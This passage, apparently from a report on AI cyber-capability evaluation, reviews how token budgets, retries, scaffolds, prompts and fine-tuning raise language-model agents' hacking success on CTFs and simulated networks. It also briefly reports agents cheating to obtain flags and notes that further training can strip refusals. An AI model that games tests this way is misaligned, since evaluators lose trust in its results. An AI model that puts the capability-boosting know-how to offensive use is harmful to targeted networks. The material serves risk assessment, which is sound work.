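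McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, working out the results of the shorter runs by cutting their recorded runs short. Splitting the budget raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It helped less on tasks that required a long series of actions. The share solved rose from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and by about 3 points each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, splitting helped only once the total budget reached between 5 million and 10 million tokens, because shorter runs ended before the agent had made useful progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long run.

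The researchers didn't try this on hacking tasks, but the results from The Last Ones give a rough idea. As of July 2026, no model that AISI had tested could finish the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would therefore have produced no complete attack, while three runs of 33 million might have produced one.

Someone who can pay for several full-length runs has a much better chance of succeeding. With Mythos Preview's original record of 3 successes in 10, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. This assumes that every run starts with the network in the same state, which AISI can ensure by resetting its range but an attacker can't ensure on a real company's network.

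In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when an agent should start again. They gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program, where a solution can always get a little better. They compared the best solutions found at different budgets and turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

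We can use Elo ratings to calculate how fast an agent would improve if it simply kept starting over. If ten independent attempts compete against one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the group of ten wins with odds of 10 to 1, a lead of 400 Elo points. Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the task.

Several agents beat this rate early in a run, while they were still learning about the problem. After the scaffold had compacted the record a few times, they fell below it and would have done better to start again. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of head-to-head comparisons. Three sessions won't be best for every task, and none of these problems involved hacking. But an evaluator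 who tries only one very long run, or only many short ones, may miss the attacker's best option.

### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI compared the two across 78 of its CTF tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, using the cheapest successful run on each. The relationship is roughly

tokens needed ≈ c · (human time)^γ,

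where c is a constant and γ is between about 0.7 and 1. An agent with a budget of B tokens can then finish tasks that take a person up to (B/c)^(1/γ). It will fail anything longer, however skilled it is, because it runs out of tokens before it can finish. Short tasks still get a full attempt, so a tight budget mostly hides success on long ones.

As a rough guide, AISI suggests that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. From a minute to an hour, the task becomes 60 times longer but the token count grows about a thousandfold, which is a steeper rise than the formula gives.

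AISI tested GPT-5.5 on its six longest CTF tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time, so its earlier failures on that task were due to the limit.

Mythos Preview solved all six within 2.5 million tokens. The number of tokens a task requires therefore depends on the model, and the same limit can hide much more of one model's ability than another's.

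### What the budget does to a time horizon

A time horizon depends on success at long tasks, so it is especially sensitive to the token budget. AISI estimated horizons at several budgets, using a success rate of 80%. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For one other recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

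The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the numbers. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is extrapolated beyond anything the models attempted. Two months earlier, AISI could not calculate horizons without its 2.5 million cap.

The difficulty comes from how evaluators calculate a horizon. They fit an S-shaped curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer, then read off the task length at which success crosses 80%. If a model hardly ever fails, the data don't show where the curve starts to fall. AISI's July analysis still got an estimate by using a penalised fit, which discourages extreme estimates, but the result depends partly on how strong the penalty is.

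The 2-hour figure is also odd because GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the same 2.5 million limit, which is a success rate above 80% on tasks of eight hours or more. Human time is evidently a rough measure of how hard a task is for these models. The human times are also uncertain, since AISI timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Its estimate for The Last Ones rose from 14 hours in the original study to 20 soon after.

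A token budget 20 times larger increased the agents' horizon only six- or sevenfold. If the token limit were the only thing stopping them, they should have been able to finish tasks at least 20 times longer. Either agents also fail long tasks for other reasons, or the suite has too few long tasks to measure the full gain.

Another group, Lyptus Research, found a similar effect, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

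The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's report on these findings gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

A horizon that doubles every 80 days grows about 24-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 50 days grows about 158-fold. The second growth factor is nearly seven times the first, about the same as the ratio between the 14-hour and 2-hour estimates. So if the trends are right, the same increase in budget would have helped the best models of a year earlier very little.

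The 60% does not apply to AISI's better-known doubling time of 4.7 months. That estimate starts in late 2024 and leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were well above the trend. Both trends also rest on a small number of models. Some of the growth in time horizons may have been easy to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's software tasks get only slightly harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If hacking tasks are similar, a model that starts with a 16-minute horizon, as Sonnet 4.5 did, can double it with little real improvement.

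### When more tokens don't help

A large token budget doesn't make up for a weak model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gave GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model it had tested, 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. The model kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a specific hacking skill or had trouble keeping a long plan going.

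Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, got further on the same budget. NIST reported that it reached step 17 on average and completed the range in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them completed the range in seven of ten attempts.

A low token limit doesn't always distort comparisons between models. AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed models that performed most like it on CTF tasks. The matches stayed the same when it raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks. A low limit may therefore be enough to estimate how far one model trails another, but measuring what a model can do requires a longer test.

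Extra attempts also have limits. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, retries made no difference for the two models that always succeeded or for GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed.

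## How much do prompts, scaffolds and tools add?

Retries can't help a model that fails a task every time, but a different scaffold sometimes can. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested one model on 40 simulated company networks. The model succeeded on 3 with a command line and an expert's prompt, and on 37 with a more elaborate scaffold. Other studies that kept the model fixed found much smaller differences, and sometimes none. The gain depends on the model, the length of the task, and how much of the work the scaffold's makers had already done.

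### What a scaffold supplies

Besides running commands and condensing long records, a scaffold can keep a separate list of important details, such as passwords and the machines the agent controls. It can also make the model write a plan before acting.

Other features help agents carry out the plan. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) covers agents that look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. It describes one scaffold with tools that stay open between commands, one that divides the work among three agents, and one that blocks commands the system can't run.

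Singer and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how agents fail without such help. Agents that typed their own commands pursued irrelevant goals, made mistakes in those commands and relied on fragile ways of controlling the machines they had taken over. They completed only 1% to 30% of the steps the attacks required, depending on the model.

### The first large gains

In 2024, changing the scaffold often improved results substantially. Meta had reported that models succeeded on 5% of its buffer-overflow tests and 24% of its advanced memory-corruption tests. Google's Project Zero modified the agent and raised those rates to 100% and 76%.

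The same year, Abramovich and colleagues built EnIGMA, a scaffold with interactive tools, and solved 72 of InterCode's 100 tasks. Turtayev and colleagues then reached their 95% without interactive tools. The gap is smaller than it looks because Turtayev's group excluded 15 tasks, most of which needed unavailable internet resources. If EnIGMA's 72 successes were all among the remaining 85 tasks, its score on those was 85%.

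Turtayev's group also provides a cleaner comparison, with the same model, GPT-4o, in two scaffolds. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks in a basic scaffold with ten attempts at each, and 79 in an improved scaffold with five attempts at each. The improved scaffold had more tools, allowed more turns, and prompted the model to plan and to reason before each command.

The best version used a stronger model for planning and solved 81 tasks. The researchers changed one feature at a time to measure its effect. Removing the feature that forced the model's output into a readable format reduced the number of tasks solved by 8, while removing the planning step reduced it by only 3. Cutting the limit from 30 turns to 10 reduced it by 4. A more sophisticated method, which explored several lines of attack in parallel, brought no improvement. Much of the gain on these easy tasks therefore came from removing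 ordinary obstacles such as unreadable output.

### Asking outsiders to build the agents

An evaluator's own team may not think of the best scaffold. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) invited outsiders to try, by running an AI track in a hacking contest with $7,500 in prizes in March 2025. They work at Palisade Research, which also produced the Turtayev study.

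The organisers chose 20 challenges and expected an AI to solve about half of them. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19. One of the four was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with only a prompt for CTFs added. Another had taken its developer 17 hours to design, and a third, CAI, had taken its team about 500. The contest was too easy to show whether the extra work helped.

The agents' scores differed more in a harder contest a week later, where CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade hadn't designed its set-up to do. Someone who saw only Palisade's score would have badly underestimated what AI agents could do at the time. However, the teams didn't all use the same model, so these results don't show how much of the difference came from the scaffold.

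Crowdsourcing also depends on who takes part. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI and none accepted, though another such start-up joined without an invitation. A public contest can show that an evaluator's score was too low, but teams with the best private scaffolds may never enter.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, controlled for the model. They tested three general-purpose coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Pi), none designed for hacking, on 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications from the security company XBOW. They ran each set-up on every task twice.

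| Agent | Model | Prompt | Solved, first pass | Solved, second pass | Solved in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5 | Default | 70 | 70 | 81 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5 | Default | 57 | 54 | 67 |
| Pi | GPT-5 | Default | 58 | 46 | 65 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | Detailed security instructions | 64 | 58 | 68 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | Security instructions as system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | Default | 84 | 82 | 92 |
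| Codex | GPT-5.5 | Default | 96 | 96 | 99 |

With GPT-5, Codex averaged 67%, and the other two agents averaged 53% and 50%. Codex explored for longer than the others, which stopped early. It may also suit GPT-5 better, since OpenAI makes both.

With both versions of the security prompt, the agent solved fewer tasks than with the default set-up and cost more to run. Two passes are too few to prove that the prompts did harm, because 22 tasks changed between solved and unsolved across two runs of the default set-up. But a large benefit is unlikely. Singer's agents also did badly with a prompt that an expert helped write. A prompt seems to help more when it contains facts about the target. In AgentCyberRange, concrete hints about a flaw's location doubled the agent's score on web tasks.

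Dhakal and colleagues then compared Codex with two scaffolds built for penetration testing. MAPTA scored 76.9% with GPT-5, 9.6 points above Codex, and PentestGPT V2 scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2, 5.2 points above Codex. These gaps are rough estimates, because the researchers took both scaffolds' scores from earlier papers and had to repair about 40 of the tasks for their own runs. Running Codex twice and counting a success in either pass gave 77.9% with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2, slightly more than the specialised scaffolds.

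*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider spread among five scaffolds running the same mid-range model, alias2-mini, on 33 Cybench tasks. Claude Code and Codex solved 15 each, two others solved 10 each, and CAI solved 7. CAI had been the best AI entry in Palisade's harder contest, but in this test it had a spending cap of $10 and a limit of 100 turns per task. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and CAI.

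The Alias study concludes that combining scaffolds is the best approach, since each solved some tasks that others missed. The best single scaffold solved 15 tasks, four of the scaffolds together solved 17, and agents that shared their findings while working solved 19. But a second run of the same scaffold also solves new tasks. In Dhakal's test, a second run raised Codex's total with GPT-5 from 70 to 81, a larger relative gain than the Alias study's increase from 15 to 17. The Alias study doesn't compare a second scaffold with a second run, so it can't show which is the better use of an attacker's money.

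Scaffolds may matter more on long, open-ended attacks. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 in several scaffolds, with permission, on a university network of about 8,000 machines, and scored each agent on the severity and difficulty of the flaws it found. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. On Cybench, it solved 48.6% of tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference they attribute to chance.

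ARTEMIS adds a task list, notes and a supervisor that hands work to other agents. These features are not much needed for a short puzzle. ARTEMIS also kept working for the full ten hours that counted, while Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours. Part of the apparent scaffold effect therefore comes from running for longer. The researchers ran each set-up only once. ARTEMIS produced about six valid findings and the others about four each, a smaller difference than in their scores.

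A scaffold that helps one model can hurt another. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) used AI to build scaffolds for defensive security tasks. A scaffold designed for the model Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 percentage points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. Gemma gained 32.2 points from a scaffold built for it. Evaluators often use one standard scaffold to compare models fairly, but this may underestimate some models much more than others.

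### Expertise built into the scaffold

Incalmo, the scaffold behind the increase from 3 networks to 37, leaves only the planning to the language model. The model chooses among five broad actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine. Programs written by experts then carry out the chosen action. Other software keeps a map of the network and possible routes through it.

Both set-ups used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network, with no defenders. Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if the agent reached at least one important machine or set of data in any trial. Incalmo reached at least one in all five trials on 28 of the networks.

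To find out where the gain came from, the researchers tested Incalmo on ten of the networks with parts of it changed or removed. When they replaced the five broad actions with 19 narrower ones, none of the ten models they tried succeeded on any network. Hiding the map and routes from the model had a smaller effect, reducing the number of networks on which it succeeded by between one and five.

Incalmo's developers then replaced its five expert-written programs with agents run by Claude Sonnet 3.5, which also did the planning. This system failed on all three networks tested, but it succeeded on all three when they replaced only the program for moving between machines. Each replacement agent was limited to ten interactions per action, so a higher limit might have helped. Still, most of Incalmo's advantage seems to come from the human skill written into its code.

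The model did contribute something, since Caldera, an older attack tool with more than 1,000 ready-made actions but no language model, also made little progress on the ten networks. But Incalmo's tools may fit these networks unusually well. Anthropic's *Cyber toolkits*, an account of the same research, says that Incalmo's makers built some of the tools with the test scenarios in mind and that attacks on real networks would require new ones.

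Whether an evaluation should count this expertise depends on its purpose. The Princeton group excluded outside help because it wanted to know what the model itself contributes. A defender who wants to know what attackers can do should include such help, because Singer and colleagues have published Incalmo's code and an attacker can use it without being able to write it. An evaluator can serve both purposes by reporting results with and without such a scaffold.

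A stronger AI model can also provide the expertise. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), leading models built scaffolds for a weaker one on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's average score from 0.49 to 0.91, mainly by moving work out of the model and into ordinary code. On one test, the code could work out the answers from regularities in the questions. The tests did not involve hacking, but they show how a scaffold can raise a score without bringing out more of the model's ability.

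### Do better models need less help?

Anthropic later tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with only standard hacking tools. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, where Sonnet 3.5 had succeeded only with the Incalmo toolkit. But on 5 of the 9 networks Anthropic tried, Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress without Incalmo.

Web hacking has changed in a similar way. PentestGPT V2 reported 91% on the XBOW tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, and plain Codex now averages 92% with GPT-5.5. *Cochise* (2026) describes researchers gradually replacing complex scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved, and asks whether special security scaffolds are needed only temporarily.

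More data exist for software engineering, where *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores for the same models in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, a spread of 20 points. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which the survey groups together, the spread was only 4.4 points, from 73.2% to 77.6%.

Some of this narrowing is inevitable, because a model that already scores 73% has less room to improve. A fairer measure is the share of the worst scaffold's failures that the best scaffold removes. That share was about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 16% for the Opus models, so the effect shrank, though by less than the gap in raw scores did.

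The same calculation for web hacking gives a different result. With GPT-5, MAPTA removed about 29% of Codex's failures, and with GPT-5.2, PentestGPT V2 removed about 26%. The gain in points nearly halved, but the share of failures removed hardly changed. The comparison is weak evidence either way because it involves two different scaffolds.

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) argues that scaffolds matter more than new models, because on every benchmark it reviewed, putting a model in a scaffold added more than moving to the next generation of model. But this compares an agent with a model on its own, so it includes the huge gain from giving a model any way to run commands. Improving a scaffold that already works adds less. In Dhakal's tests, the specialised scaffolds added 5 to 10 points, while moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added 25, although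 the newer model also had a higher spending limit.

This evidence suggests that scaffolds help less on any given task as models get better at it, but still help on harder tasks. GPT-5 no longer needed ARTEMIS for Cybench but did much better with it on a large network. None of these studies tested this directly by running several generations of models in the same scaffolds on difficult network attacks.

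### Small models on narrower tasks

An attacker might need only a small, cheap model if the system around it is capable enough. Fort made a version of this argument in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Fort works for AISLE, which has its own bug-finding system and therefore a commercial interest in the conclusion.

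Fort asked eight small or inexpensive models to assess the function containing one of these flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found the flaw, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. Fort later showed models the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one correctly judged it safe in all three runs, and most still reported the flaw.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the models had been told where to look and given hints about what to find. Fort acknowledges that the tests don't show small models finding and exploiting such flaws on their own.

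David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, removed some of this help. They gave three models the whole file containing a flaw, or both files where there were two, and left them to find it. The models found the right flaw in 6 of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times and a Claude model once. (The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier of the much older Opus 4.) The open-weight Kimi K2 found none in 18 attempts, although it submitted 21 suspected flaws.

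Both studies tested Kimi K2 on the same FreeBSD flaw. It found the flaw every time when Fort gave it the vulnerable function, but never in three attempts when David and Gervais had it search nearly 3,000 lines. Being given the function may not explain the whole gap, because the prompts differed, the model versions may have differed, and David and Gervais allowed only 20 turns at each stage. Still, picking out the function seems to have been a large part of the work. A real attacker would also have to find the right file.

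Software can do some of this narrowing. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that small models found the FreeBSD flaw when the company ran them systematically across the whole codebase. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher describes finding previously unknown flaws with a special scaffold and several models, including the open-weight GLM 5.1. An attacker who scans everything with a cheap model still has to separate real flaws from false alarms, and most of the models in Fort's test were bad at that.

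Finding a flaw is also easier than using it. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested open-weight models in a single scaffold on ten tasks that required them to build an input file that triggers a known flaw. In almost every run, the model named the vulnerable function and the missing check, but many runs failed because it couldn't build exactly the right file. On the tasks hard enough to separate the models, no model with fewer than 27 billion parameters succeeded. The best 27-billion-parameter set-up solved two-thirds of those tasks on a single consumer graphics card.

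## How much does light fine-tuning add, and what changes when weights are public?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can also train it further. Many researchers have shown that further training can remove a model's refusals, and it can also add skill. Refusals often matter little in hacking tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss never refused a task in the company's cyber tests, and AISI met few refusals from the leading open-weight models of mid-2026.

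The Princeton group's training on 33 successful runs gave contradictory results. In three larger experiments, all published in August 2025, the effect ranged from a clear gain to almost none. The difference seems to come from how much agent training the developer had already given the model.

### Training on solved hacking tasks

Training data for hacking agents is scarce because organisers of hacking contests usually shut down their servers when the contest ends, and public write-ups of solutions leave out most of the failed steps. A group at Monash University and Amazon tried two ways to address this shortage.

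Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, rebuilt 658 old contest tasks so that agents could attempt them again. Two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted them, sometimes with a published solution as a hint. The researchers kept at most two successful runs per task, which left 486 runs covering 274 tasks. The same group's *Cyber-Zero* (2025) used no working tasks. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played the hacker, and another, which could see a published solution, made up the computer's replies. This produced 9,464 runs.

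The group fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 on each set of runs and tested them on 323 tasks from InterCode, NYU CTF and Cybench.

| Qwen3 model | Training runs | InterCode | NYU CTF | Cybench | All 323 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 41.8% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| | 486 (CTF-Dojo) | 53.8% | 4.2% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| | 9,464 (Cyber-Zero) | 64.8% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 23.2% |
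| 14 billion | None | 60.4% | 2.6% | 12.5% | 20.1% |
| | 486 | 71.4% | 5.7% | 17.5% | 25.7% |
| | 9,464 | 73.6% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | None | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| | 486 | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| | 9,464 | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |

Training on CTF-Dojo raised the number of tasks the largest model solved from 71 to 103. Half of the 32 extra tasks were school-level puzzles from InterCode. The effect is still substantial, since the smallest model slightly outscored an untrained model four times its size after training on Cyber-Zero.

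However, training mostly brought the models up to the level of their teacher, DeepSeek-V3, which averaged 30.3% on these tasks. An attacker with enough hardware to run DeepSeek-V3 could have downloaded it and done nearly as well without any training.

Some of the gain may also come from learning to use the scaffold, since the Cyber-Zero runs follow the format of EnIGMA and the group tested its models in an updated version of EnIGMA. One of the models it trained was a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had specialised for software engineering. Its score rose from 12.7% to 26.3%, but the general coding model it was built on, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 23.2% with no hacking training. Most of the increase therefore recovered performance lost in the earlier specialisation.

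The Princeton group also used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which allows a rough comparison between training and retries. Training on Cyber-Zero raised the model's InterCode score from 68.1% to 71.4%, or three more tasks. In the Princeton study, ten plain attempts raised the score from 58% to 81%. Training helped more on the harder NYU CTF tasks, where it doubled the score from 4.7% to 9.9%.

Hints in the prompt also helped about as much as fine-tuning. On CTF-Dojo's own tasks, adding published solutions to the prompt raised the 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 17.2% to 24.3% without fine-tuning, although only 23% of the tasks had a matching solution. An attacker facing a new target has no published solution, so these hints are less useful outside a contest.

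Training on a small number of runs may not improve a model. After training on 100 CTF-Dojo runs, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 19.8%, compared with 20.1% before. This is consistent with how weak the evidence is that training on 33 runs helps.

The CTF-Dojo gains may be somewhat overstated. Zhuo and colleagues sampled three attempts per task for CTF-Dojo and one for Cyber-Zero, yet list identical scores for the untrained models in both papers. If they counted a task as solved when any of the three attempts succeeded, the CTF-Dojo models had an unfair advantage.

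*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points to another weakness in CTF-Dojo, which accepts a run for training if it produced the right flag, however the agent got it. Kouremetis and colleagues found that agents often cheat on CTF tasks, and training on such runs could teach a model shortcuts that are useless against a real target. Zhuo and colleagues checked a fifth of their runs by hand, but they were looking for text copied from the hints.

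### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI considered a much richer attacker. Before the company released gpt-oss, they asked how dangerous a skilled team could make it with millions of dollars' worth of computing. They assumed the team understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning and can collect its own training data, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this team with OpenAI's own training system.

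The researchers trained the larger version of gpt-oss (about 120 billion parameters) on 264 CTF tasks. They gave the model a command line and a web browser, and blocked sites that contained solutions. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a separate set of professional-level contest tasks for the final test.

The training raised the score on the professional tasks slightly, but by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

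Simpler methods also helped little. Fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful runs by a predecessor of o3 added at most four percentage points, as did having it propose several next steps and pick the best.

Retries could raise the score, but only in very large numbers. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks. They used the formula

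pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. With α = 1, the attempts are independent. With α = 0.5, to take an example, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones. The researchers think so many attempts may be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

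They attribute the small gain to the extensive training gpt-oss had already had as an agent. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with hacking. The browser didn't make up for this, since the model left it unused 74% of the time and found something useful with it only 4% of the time.

The study is less of a worst case than its title suggests. The researchers counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so their score would barely reflect training that made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. Such training would still help an attacker who gets only one attempt. The researchers also used a basic scaffold and acknowledge that more elaborate ones, including the one by Singer and colleagues, might have raised the scores. An attacker could combine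 training with a better scaffold, which the study didn't test.

It also leaves open whether gpt-oss gave attackers anything new. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models on biology, but only with o3 on hacking.

### What heavier training can do

Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a stronger open-weight model since. The closest evidence comes from a developer's work on its own model. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

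Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended network, in one of ten attempts. K3.1 Pro has since completed a better-protected network in three of ten. The networks differ, so these results don't measure how much the further training added, and that training was a large effort by the model's own developer. But the results suggest that further training can add more than the small effect it had on gpt-oss.

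Light fine-tuning seems to help most when the developer's own training left out something basic, such as practice at working as an agent. Developers now do much more agent training themselves, so a few hundred examples probably add less to a leading model than they added to Qwen3. A well-funded group that can run large-scale reinforcement learning might still gain a lot.

Few attackers could retrain K3.1 Pro this way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 90 times as many as the model in the Princeton experiment. At one byte per parameter, just holding the model would take 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training takes more memory. The risk envelope for an amateur may therefore include new prompts, scaffolds and retries on this model but no retraining, while the envelope for a government would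 include retraining too.

### What changes when the weights are public

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because people can copy the model and run it where nobody can monitor its use. Public weights also have benefits, such as keeping private data in-house, adapting a model to a specialised job and doing safety research that requires access to the weights.

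An evaluator therefore has to consider a wider range of modifications when weights are public. For a closed model, the company controls whether and how customers can retrain it, and can ask for new tests when that changes. For an open-weight model, the range includes every modification within an attacker's budget, whether or not the developer hears of it, and methods invented after the release. If a better scaffold appears a year later, it will work on copies the developer can't recall, so the results of even a thorough pre-release test can become an underestimate.

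OpenAI accepted part of this argument for its own release. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The company's internal safety group reviewed the worst-case study and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards.

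Developers can also defend a release by showing that it adds little to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues give this comparison some weight but warn against relying on it alone. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass this test while the small gains add up to a dangerous level of capability.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

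AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performs about as well as an open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. For open-weight models released from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. In July 2026, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months.

The newer range comes from GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model released four months earlier on short tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier on simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest closed model even when new. A single figure for the lag therefore leaves out a good deal of variation. AISI has less confidence in the network results because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

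AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to find their best configurations. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the time horizon of the best closed models doubles every D days, a modification that multiplies an open-weight model's horizon by g reduces its lag by

D · log₂(g) days.

If the horizon doubles every 80 days, a modification that doubled it would shorten a five-month lag by 80 days, or about half. The fine-tuning studies report success rates rather than horizons, so they don't give a value for g.

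The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. On The Last Ones, the model reached step 17 on average, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6 had with the same token budget. Because Opus 4.6 came out in February, this suggests a lag of about five months.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. NIST reported that it scored 32% on *ExploitBench*, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it didn't achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

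The institutes called their results preliminary and ran only selected tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They also had to test it before outsiders could modify it. Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed reported, so anyone with enough hardware can now try other configurations.

### The result for Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newer model with an Anthropic model from June. AISI used three new networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the detailed results:

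| Network | Where the agent starts | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside the network | Completed 3 of 10 | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside, with no passwords | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed 0 of 10, reaching step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | – | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the two models could still differ by a modest amount in either direction. Both failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so those results can't show which is better. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI didn't test other skills such as exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weak.

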